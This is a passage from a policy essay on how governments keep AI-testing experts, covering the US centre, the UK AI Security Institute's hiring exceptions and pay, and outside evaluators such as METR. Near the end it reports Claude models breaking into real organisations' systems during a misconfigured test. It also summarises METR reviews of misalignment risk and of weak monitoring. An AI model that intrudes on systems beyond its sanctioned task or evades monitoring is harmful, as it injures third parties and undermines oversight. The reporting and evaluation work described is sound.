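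Money also limits the tools. Besides the regular $10 million a year, Transformer lists a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and overheads, the regular allocation pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Being able to appoint people quickly helps little without money to pay them, and it doesn't affect who becomes director or whether the White House reads the results.

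### Why experts need influence

A unit that loses influence could still lose its expertise later. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) gives a formal argument for why this should happen. In the model, only some officials care about policy. Any official can work to become an expert, but the expertise is useful mainly in that job. The legislature decides how much discretion to give officials according to its own interests at the time. Discretion rewards only the officials who care about policy, so only they will become experts and stay in order to have it.

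A much simplified version of the condition fits on one line. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to spend months learning how a new kind of model fails. Let *b* be the value the researcher puts on a year in which their findings shape decisions, *p* the chance of that happening in any given year, and *s* the chance of still being in the job a year later. If *c* is the personal cost of acquiring the expertise, the effort is worthwhile when:

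p × b × 1/(1 − s) > c

The fraction 1/(1 − s) is the expected number of years in the job, counting the first. Salary does not appear, because in this version the government pays the same whether or not the researcher makes the effort. An official who doesn't care about policy has a *b* of zero and will never make the effort.

Take a researcher who values a year of influence at $40,000 and puts the cost of the expertise at $60,000.

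| Chance of influence each year (p) | Chance of keeping the job each year (s) | Expected years in the job | Expected benefit | Worth the effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 5 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | 5 | $40,000 | No |
| 50% | 60% | 2.5 | $50,000 | No |
| 90% | 60% | 2.5 | $90,000 | Yes |

In the first row the researcher becomes an expert. A fall in either expected influence or expected job security is enough to change that decision, even if nobody has dismissed the researcher or cut the unit's budget. A tester who watches the White House remove a director after four days may lower their estimates of both *p* and *s* the same day.

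The American centre does seem to have had little influence in 2026. That year the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the model concerned a few days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the tests seem to have mattered little.

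Gailmard and Patty also conclude that governments must accept politicisation to get expertise, because the people willing to become experts are those with views about policy. In AI testing, the best candidates have often chosen to work for a particular company or on a particular danger, and a new administration may read that history as a sign of hostile opinions. If it responds by giving them less influence, they have less reason to stay, whatever their opinions are.

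Knowledge of how frontier models fail is valuable outside government, so a researcher might acquire it just to get a better job later. In that case, influence matters more to whether the researcher stays than to whether they acquire the knowledge. Someone who turns down an extra $200,000 a year from a developer, with a 50 per cent chance of influence, must value a year of influence at $400,000 or more. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, the figure rises to $1 million. Few people value influence that much, so a unit that depends on its researchers' public spirit could lose many of them after a modest political setback.

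Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) are somewhat more hopeful. They model agencies where politicians cannot make a binding promise not to meddle, and find that well-designed pay and promotion rules can partly make up for this. The right rules depend heavily on whether the staff's expertise is valuable in the private sector, as AI testers' expertise plainly is.

If findings get distorted on their way up the hierarchy, as Downs expected, however, growth could lower *p* without any election. The inequality therefore does not settle whether politics matters more than age.

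### Do officials leave when the government changes?

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016), the largest study of this question, gives the political view some support. It estimated how elections and political disagreement affect departures among career officials, using the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four presidential transitions (NBER, *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*).

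They found that the civil service as a whole was very stable. The exceptions were mostly senior career staff in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. In some of those agencies, political factors raised senior turnover by an estimated 30.9 per cent over an administration's first three years. This is a relative increase, so if 10 of every 100 senior officials would have left anyway, about 13 did. They also saw signs that some lower-level executives stayed because vacancies at the top gave them hope of promotion, which would partly offset the loss.

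Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found less support for this view in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to compare individual officials' party allegiance with the president's. Political appointees came and went with their party, but they found no political cycle in the civil service. At any given time, a sizeable share of career officials were working for leaders from the other party.

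The two findings can both be true, because an effect confined to senior people in a few agencies could disappear in an average across the whole civil service. The studies also define political alignment differently. Bolton and colleagues classify agencies by outlook, while Spenkuch and colleagues classify individuals by party. A Republican who believes in an agency's mission might still leave when a Republican president abandons it.

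Neither study measures lost expertise, and both cover periods that ended before the mass dismissals of 2025. On their evidence, an ordinary change of president leads a few extra senior people in every hundred to leave an agency, which is too few to ruin a technical unit. The changes at the American centre were more targeted, and the centre is small enough for a few departures to matter. Transformer put the British staff at more than three times the American in July 2026, so the centre probably had no more than 60 to 80 people. Losing three senior officials to the White House would be a large loss of leadership for a unit of that size, even if all three did useful work there.

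### Two readings of the White House move

By November the transfer had taken a looser form. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that people close to the president could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should do such work.

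Other observers think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters. This explanation has some merit. In July, Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had already made the centre's work one of its main ways of judging which new models were a real step up in ability. But Transformer's account of the export controls suggests that the centre still had no direct role in the decisions.

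Both readings could be right. In the last row of the table, a researcher has less job security but a 90 per cent chance of influence, and the effort is still worthwhile. Testers might accept a precarious job if the president's advisers acted on their results. But this influence depends on access to a few individuals, who may leave office or lose interest. It may also depend on bringing welcome news, in which case the researcher has to choose between influence and candour.

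Publication would help outsiders tell which reading is correct. If the centre resumed publishing its tests of American models, companies and academics could check them for signs of interference. While it publishes little, outsiders can't tell a muted finding from an honest one. They could more easily see whether the promised money arrives, and as of early November the allocation was still $10 million.

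### The pessimist's reply

A pessimist can accept the dates in this history and still reject the conclusion that politics matters more than age. They would argue that the shocks did so much harm because the centre had never been secure. In July 2026 no statute set out its duties. Its role as the industry's main contact came from Lutnick's designation, its access to models came from voluntary agreements, and part of its money was a loan. On this view, all of these could be withdrawn, much like the special permissions that disappear through absorption, and an election only determined when that happened.

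Some members of Congress evidently agree with the diagnosis. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules then allowed. The bill would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A more ambitious draft by two House members would authorise $100 million.

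A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do less to protect the centre's staff and leader. More insulated American agencies have tended to last longer. Yet Congress established NIST itself in 1901, and the administration still planned to dismiss about 500 of its staff. A law setting out the centre's duties might not have kept Burns in the job either. The pessimist's answer is that a secure unit needs not only legal duties but also staff with tenure, money for several years and a leader whom politicians cannot easily remove. The American centre had none of these when the government changed, so we cannot tell from its history how a well-protected unit would have fared.

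## The case that good design can keep the experts

Optimists argue that expert units decline because of particular rules, such as slow recruitment and rigid pay bands, so a government that changes those rules can keep its experts. The UK institute is a better test of this argument than the American centre. Neither has a statutory basis, but since 2024 the UK institute has had a special route for hiring specialists, and it pays them far more than ordinary civil servants earn.

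### The legal route around open competition

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs. Section 12 allows the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, to waive this requirement when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of waiver, of which Exception 1, for temporary appointments, matters most for AISI. The Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* allows a department to use it when a job is so urgent or so short that a full competition would be impractical or disproportionate. The appointment can last up to two years.

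Departments can usually apply these exceptions themselves. But they need the Commission's advance approval to appoint anyone at director level, or anyone in a lower grade whose pay reaches the bottom of the director's pay band, which was £100,000 in June 2026. AISI's more senior engineers and researchers earn more than this, so without a special arrangement DSIT would have had to make a separate case for each one it hired by exception.

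AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs needed specialised AI skills which the government could not find among its existing staff.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". Under an ordinary exception at this level, a department finds a candidate and then asks for permission to appoint that person. A class approval gives the department permission in advance to fill a limited number of jobs of a certain kind with anyone who meets the conditions. These conditions, or "guardrails", cover the type of role and the method of recruitment. AISI must give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments, and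 the Commission monitors its compliance.

The Commission later expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions, and it credits AISI's regular reporting for this. It has since given class approvals to other organisations. These approvals probably also save time for the Commission, which considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, or about 40 a month (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*).

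In return for this freedom, AISI accepts that some of its appointments are made public. Twice a year the Civil Service Commission names people whom departments have appointed at Pay Band 2 or above under class approvals, or under "bulk" approvals for groups of named individuals. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) has 33 entries, mostly from April to October 2025. Fifteen are AISI staff on 24-month terms, including research engineers, the heads of testing and alignment, and the chief information security officer. The other 18 are secondments, such as lawyers on loan to the competition regulator for a few months. AISI was therefore the only body on the list using these approvals to hire temporary staff of its own. The true number of AISI exceptions is higher, because the list omits people below the pay threshold and anyone whose name the government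 keeps confidential.

This history does not fit the absorption sequence, because AISI's permission grew between 2024 and January 2026 and the regulator that might have objected became its advocate. The guardrails also address the auditor's reasonable complaint about missing records by requiring AISI to show how it assessed each person. Class approvals are harder to attack as one unit's privilege now that other organisations have them.

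The Commission published this account as an example of good regulation and quoted Jade Leung praising the arrangement, so neither party had much reason to dwell on problems. The account also omits the size of the allowance and the number of people AISI hired.

A unit that appoints staff by exception can face tighter rules because of appointments made elsewhere. In the summer of 2024, public interest in several appointments across the civil service led the Commission to review exceptions that departments had approved themselves. It was largely satisfied, but still told every department to adopt fuller forms, stronger internal challenge and several stages of authorisation. These requirements are the kind of rule-making that Downs described. When the Commission checked again from December 2025, about half of the departments had done everything it asked and the rest had done part of it. AISI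 also depended on this kind of exception. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists 15 appointments by exception over about six weeks that summer, including five technical staff at the institute in grades well below director. Class approvals protect AISI only for the appointments they cover.

### How long hiring takes

The Commission says leading AI specialists are used to starting work one week after applying. Neither the Commission nor AISI gives a figure for how long the institute takes to hire.

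Hiring at the AI Security Institute (AISI) probably takes much longer than a week. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, a technical applicant sends a CV and a short statement, completes one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and has two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. A good technology company might ask for much the same, but AISI must then complete any security vetting the job requires.

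Vetting also undoes part of AISI's advantage over the American centre in recruiting foreigners. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher in San Francisco could therefore qualify for a visa and still be unable to take the job. Some posts need no clearance, so AISI still has some room to recruit from abroad.

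Class approvals remove the wait for the regulator to consider each senior candidate, but they don't shorten vetting or the notice period a candidate owes a current employer. To find out how much time the reform saved, an outsider would need the typical number of days from application to first day of work, before and after the pilot.

### How the institute builds a salary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a large "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. Its job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* gives the full pay range. The last column of the table shows how much of the total comes from the allowance.

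| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total package | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 | 45–52% |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 | 50–55% |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 | 47–51% |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 | 45–49% |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | 53% |

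The allowance is normal taxable pay. Keeping it separate from base salary lets AISI double someone's pay without moving them to a higher grade, where they might have to manage people instead of testing models. It also costs the government less than paying the same amount as salary, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to the pension and nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the contribution is about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 on a plain salary of £145,000.

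A weakness of this design is that an allowance is probably easier to cut or freeze than a salary, because the person's grade and base pay would stay the same. About half of every specialist's pay therefore depends on an arrangement that someone has to keep defending. AISI already has to explain in the advert that the role falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs.

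The next table compares the top package with other salaries. The company figures come from the salary-tracking site Levels, as reported in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), a technology news item that drew on a Financial Times report. They date from September 2025, so current pay may be higher.

| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Median civil servant | £35,680 |
| AISI pay and reward lead | £44,620 |
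| AISI deputy director, talent and operations | £81,000–£117,800 |
| AISI researcher or engineer, top level | £145,000 |
| AISI director | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Software engineer at Meta | $212,000–$3.7 million (about £158,000–£2.8 million) |
| Software engineer at OpenAI | $238,000–$1.34 million (about £177,000–£1 million) |

A top-level researcher at AISI earns about four times as much as the median civil servant, and about a fifth less than the lowest-paid software engineer at OpenAI. The allowance makes AISI competitive with universities and many ordinary technology firms, but AISI cannot match the leading AI companies, which by 2025 were offering the most sought-after engineers more than $10 million.

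Optimists can reply that government pay doesn't need to match industry pay. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty" in government. A £76,000 allowance doesn't explain that choice, but it can make the choice affordable for someone with a London mortgage who already wants the work. AISI also offers things that few employers can, including access to models before release, freedom to publish, and a direct line to the prime minister's office. If influence keeps experts in government, as Gailmard and Patty argue, that direct line may matter more than the money.

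But tours of duty are temporary, and the same newspaper described recruitment as a challenge. The allowance could also cause resentment among staff, because a top-level researcher earns more than the maximum salary of the deputy director who runs operations.

### A team to handle the rules

AISI has its own operations team, which covers recruitment, personnel, finance, buildings and security engineering. Most units its size would leave much of this to their parent department. When AISI advertised for someone to lead the team in March 2026, it compared the job to that of a company's chief operating officer and wanted a person who knew "the difference between process that enables speed and process that kills it".

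This idea is more useful than the usual complaint about bureaucracy because it treats procedure as something people can design well or badly. A self-service tool that lets a researcher get software without emailing three people, for example, is a procedure that saves time. The team had already built a ticketing system, live finance dashboards and a chatbot that answers questions about internal procedures. AISI was also setting up a smaller group to build tools in cycles of four to eight weeks, with permission to drop any that weren't working. If rules pile up because nobody has the job of removing them, as Downs's account implies, giving somebody that job is a sensible remedy.

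Operations staff also make staff mix a less reliable warning sign. If one operations officer saves ten researchers half a day a week each, the institute gains the equivalent of a full-time researcher even though its technical share falls. AISI's many non-technical staff could be crowding out the specialists or doing their paperwork, and you can't tell which from headcount alone.

The team can make outside rules less of a burden, but it cannot repeal them. In the March advert, for example, AISI described what it would expect of a candidate "from outside government", yet accepted only applicants who already held active security clearance, which few people outside government have. The team is also not fully independent. According to another advert, the AI Security Institute's *People Data Lead*, AISI manages its own personnel team with expert support from DSIT's human resources staff. The government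 has since broken up DSIT.

### A sister unit that could not fill its posts

The Incubator for AI (i.AI) is a useful comparison. The government launched it in November 2023, the same month as the institute, to build AI tools for the civil service, and it later moved into DSIT too. It also presented itself as an elite technical team inside government. It began with 30 people, and in February 2024 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised 70. Civil Service World's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* quoted a minister as saying that it had 43 that September. By June 2025 it had 46.

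Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times, reported that i.AI spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the 2024–25 financial year. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT said the shortfall was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment". The department later told reporters that it did not recognise claims about hiring problems and that finding the best talent could take time. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the first is more informative because it explains a specific figure.

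Even so, unfilled posts explain only part of the gap. The unit spent £3.7 million on staff, or about £86,000 per person for 43 people. Filling the other 27 posts at that rate would have cost about £2.3 million more, a third of the £7 million left over. Perhaps other spending, such as computing and contractors, had to wait until there were people to run the projects. The budget may also have been too generous.

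A person familiar with the matter said that recently advertised posts had drawn nearly 250 applications, so a lack of applicants doesn't seem to have been the problem. More likely, it was hard to select suitable people or to hire them before they took other jobs. Average pay at i.AI was £67,300, near the bottom of AISI's technical range.

Over a similar period the institute grew quickly. The government said in a 2023 ministerial reply, published on Parallel Parliament as *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, that the taskforce had 14 researchers. By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Both units were in the same department for most of that time, so the difference suggests that AISI's hiring and pay arrangements helped. It is unclear how much they helped, because AISI also had more money and could offer researchers early access to the world's most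 advanced models. Someone who would give up much higher pay to test those models might not do the same to build software that sorts consultation responses. The comparison does show that an elite brand and a ministerial promise are not enough to fill posts.

### What is known about retention

Optimists claim that these bodies can both recruit experts quickly and keep them, but the evidence on keeping them is much thinner. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for someone to work full-time on pay, rewards and retention. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes these as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer, and refers to "complex and novel problems around pay, retention, and workforce competitiveness". Success in the job would be measured partly by whether decisions on senior pay and the technical allowance gained clarity and momentum.

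The advert suggests that two years of special arrangements had not solved the problem. It doesn't show that many people were leaving, because a well-run organisation might hire for this job before a crisis. AISI was also looking for "non-standard" ways to reward people, which would need more of the exceptional permissions it already relied on.

AISI has the figures that would settle the matter but doesn't publish them. Its People Data Lead was to maintain dashboards of joiners and leavers. The nearest public figures cover all of DSIT, of which AISI was only a small part. In another written answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said the department had about 100 joiners and 30 leavers in 2023–24, the institute's first year, and had not yet developed data on length of service.

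Hiring more people is no substitute for retaining experienced staff. A team that grows from 50 to 100 in a year while losing 15 people has hired 65, but an outsider sees only the total of 100. Two institutes of the same size could therefore have very different levels of experience.

In November 2026 AISI's careers page listed no technical roles, though it still advertised for a workplace technology engineer. A growing organisation may pause between rounds of hiring, and a new director might want to review plans first. But a lasting pause would remove the protection that rapid growth gives in Downs's theory, and departures would become noticeable.

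### Changes at the top

AISI had three directors in just over a year. In autumn 2025 Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had replaced him. Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025 but stayed on as chief technology officer.

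The next changes came in August 2026, when UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ, Henry de Zoete would be the new director, and Nate Burnikell would be chief strategy officer. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair. By November the careers page described Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as the former chief scientist and former research director, though it still carried warm quotations from them.

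Several of these moves look like continuity. Beaumont was always an interim appointment. De Zoete had founded a technology company before helping to set up the institute as a government adviser. Burnikell had been there from the start, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, first as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later as the deputy director in charge of the technical research and evaluation teams. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would run the new team responsible for the government's AI strategy. Leung now advises that team on security. Having former leaders in influential posts nearby may make an institute safer than if its founders had never left.

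The loss of senior scientists is a better reason for concern. Irving, Gal and Leung were the institute's best-known technical leaders, and none of them still works there full-time. In its June advert, AISI described the director and a chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the research officer in charge of scientific direction. In a November letter to the prime minister, it named its two directors as de Zoete and Burnikell, whose published biographies mention no careers as AI researchers. They may manage researchers very well, and other scientists may have taken over the technical leadership. But strong researchers often choose an employer so they can work with particular people, and those people are harder to replace than managers.

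The June advert also stated that the new director was expected, but not contractually required, to stay for at least three years. If de Zoete stays that long, it will be the institute's longest period under one director so far.

### When the two-year terms end

The hiring exceptions are time-limited. If the 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list began 24-month terms around the time of the report, those terms would end between April and October 2027. Some probably started earlier and will reach the limit sooner.

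AISI has several ways to keep someone at that point, and each has a drawback:

- It can ask the Commission to extend the appointment. The Commission has to approve any extension that takes the total beyond two years, and a new exception for the same person within 12 months also needs its approval.
- It can advertise a permanent post and let the person compete. Someone who already does the job well has an advantage, but must take part in a contest that a stranger could win.
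- It may be able to make the person permanent under Exception 10, which the Civil Service Commission (2024) describes as covering "suitable candidates" appointed under Exceptions 1 and 2. It isn't clear whether specialists at this pay level would qualify.

Some technical staff never face this choice. AISI also recruits specialists through open competition, and a jobs site listed the Strategic Awareness post as permanent. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many people are on fixed terms, a number the institute has not published.

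Suppose 40 of 100 technical staff hold two-year terms with evenly spread start dates, so 20 terms end each year. If half of those people leave, the institute loses 10 per cent of its technical staff annually, before counting anyone who resigns early for a better offer. In the earlier staff-mix example, the unit could keep its share of specialists without changing its recruitment at a total departure rate of 10 per cent.

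Short terms also weaken the incentive to learn things that are useful only inside the institute. On the earlier figures, two years with an even chance of influence are worth $40,000 to a researcher, less than the $60,000 cost of the expertise.

An optimist could still defend fixed terms. AI changes so fast that hiring a new specialist from a developer every two years may be better than keeping one for ten, and fixed terms make it easy for the institute to let weak performers go. But this works only if an equally good successor is ready before each specialist leaves.

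The break-up of DSIT makes renewal less certain. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The institute's government page, *AI Security Institute*, now places it there, so the DSIT label on its own website appears to be out of date. DSIT made the original business case and received the larger allowance from the Commission, but officials in a different department must now decide whether to defend both. If the five technical staff DSIT appointed by exception in summer 2024 had ordinary two-year terms, those terms ended within weeks of the reorganisation.

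The new arrangement could help as much as it hurts. The Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister, and Ilott and Leung, who led AISI when it won its hiring freedoms, are still in or near the centre of government. They can explain to new finance officials why a research engineer should earn as much as a director. Each month the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at this pay level, so outsiders will be able to check the result. Any extensions for the 15 people on its 2025 list should appear there.

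## The case for keeping the expertise outside government

A government that struggles to hire and keep AI specialists could instead have testing done by those already working at non-profit evaluators, private firms, universities or contractor-run research centres. It would need only a small core of officials to decide what to test and act on the results.

### Who favours this and why

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed an ambitious way to keep the expertise outside government. Governments would decide what outcomes they wanted and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of those regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that every leading developer should give outside evaluators the access an employee has. He compared these evaluators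 to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

An outside body can hire without a civil service competition and pay outside government bands, although a charity still can't match what developers pay. When two outside teams test the same model, a disagreement between them can reveal a blind spot that might go unnoticed at a single national institute. Politicians also have less power over outsiders. The White House was able to remove the American centre's director after four days, but it cannot dismiss the head of a charity.

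The possible arrangements differ in who controls the tester.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees secret information | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors; developers may provide free use of models | Usually the developer | The evaluator, on the developer's terms | The evaluator, mainly through its reputation |
| Accredited private firm | Usually the company that needs the test | Usually that company, from an approved list | The firm, under a confidentiality agreement | The firm, which could lose its contract or accreditation |
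| University | Government or charitable grants | The funder | Few people, since most academics lack security clearance | The researchers, through peer review and reputation |
| Contractor-run research centre | The government agency that sponsors it | The same agency | Cleared staff, who may see both state and company secrets | The agency, which can replace the contractor |
| Contractor to the EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, by tender | The contractor and the Commission | The Commission, which makes the enforcement decision |

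A company that picks and pays its own tester will tend to prefer a lenient one. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. A government could copy this for AI, but it would need someone competent to repeat the tests.

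Responsibility for errors can be just as hard to assign. An outside partner built the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems four times. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched the records and notified the victims itself, but its first search missed one of the four incidents. Staff found the missing records while gathering material to share with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped even before METR had read anything.

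### Research centres that contractors run

The United States has about forty federally funded research and development centres. A government agency sponsors each one, and a university, charity or company runs it. RAND operates several, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department.

The sponsor signs an agreement for up to five years and, before renewing it, must review whether it still needs the centre. Federal rules let the centre's staff see sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, the centre must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for government work. Its employees are not civil servants, so it can pay specialists more, although the government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse.

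This arrangement would suit AI testing well, because developers might show their models to a body that can never become a competitor. NIST, the parent of the American AI centre, already has experience with it, having sponsored such a centre for cybersecurity, run by the non-profit MITRE, since 2014.

Keeping the expertise outside government gives less protection from politics than supporters might hope. MITRE announced more than 400 job losses in Virginia in 2025 after the new administration cancelled some of its contracts. A centre that depends on one sponsor also has a reason not to bring that sponsor bad news. Organisations outside government age too, and much of what Downs wrote about rules and promotions could apply to a large research contractor. METR became independent only in 2023, so its record is too short to show how outside evaluators change over decades.

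### The EU's hired testers

The EU AI Office has its own staff but also buys specialist help. It put out a €9,080,000 tender for technical assistance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society.

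Under the AI Office's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, contractors hold workshops with officials to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause alarm. They then build evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This secrecy helps because developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but enforcement stays with the Commission.

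A consortium led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the weapons lot. Its members include the biosecurity group SecureBio, which said it already had a contract with the American centre for similar tests (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio also works for Anthropic as an evaluator. Brussels, Washington and a leading developer therefore all rely partly on the same small organisation and could all repeat any mistake it makes about a biological risk, which weakens the argument that outsourcing provides several independent opinions.

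Technopolis Group, a consultancy that won work on the social risks lot, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. That experience is valuable, but if the firm's tests exposed a gap in the code, it might be criticising its own work.

### A British market for assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) proposes that the UK institute anchor a domestic industry of firms that test AI systems. They consider the institute highly effective but think it can no longer take early access to models for granted, so they want it to be useful in other ways as well.

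The institute would first provide shared infrastructure. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. If Inspect became the industry standard, a new firm could start testing without building its own tools. The institute would also help create demand by setting requirements for testers of AI in critical services such as power and water. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers, could then certify firms that met those requirements. Government buyers would have a list of approved suppliers, and the firms could use their certificates to win private customers.

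Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The warning matters because someone has to write the certification requirements and revise them as models change, and lax requirements would give weak firms an official mark of quality. The plan therefore depends on keeping strong experts in the institute.

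The science may also be too immature for certificates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outsiders should first produce better evidence. Certification is more plausible for routine work, such as checking that a hospital's AI tool performs as advertised, than for judging the newest models.

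A shared tool also has a cost. If every firm uses Inspect, a fault in it could mislead all of them at once.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Probably the best current example of outside judgment is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the company's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

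Evaluators outside government can also fall behind the models. In June, METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones.

In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

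Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The public version of Anthropic's report also left out examples that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

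By then METR's access had improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

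The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material.

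METR learned far more in November than it had for the October review, but the public could check less of its reasoning. This may be unavoidable, because the most revealing information about a developer is often also the most useful to its competitors.

These reviews meet much of the definition of technical edge, since METR found an error that Anthropic had missed and was willing to disagree with the company in public. The blogger SE Gyges nevertheless argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot restrain Anthropic. Gyges's strongest objection is that METR lacks independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, accepts free use of developers' models, and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. In an earlier project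 covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) still described the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Judging the outsiders

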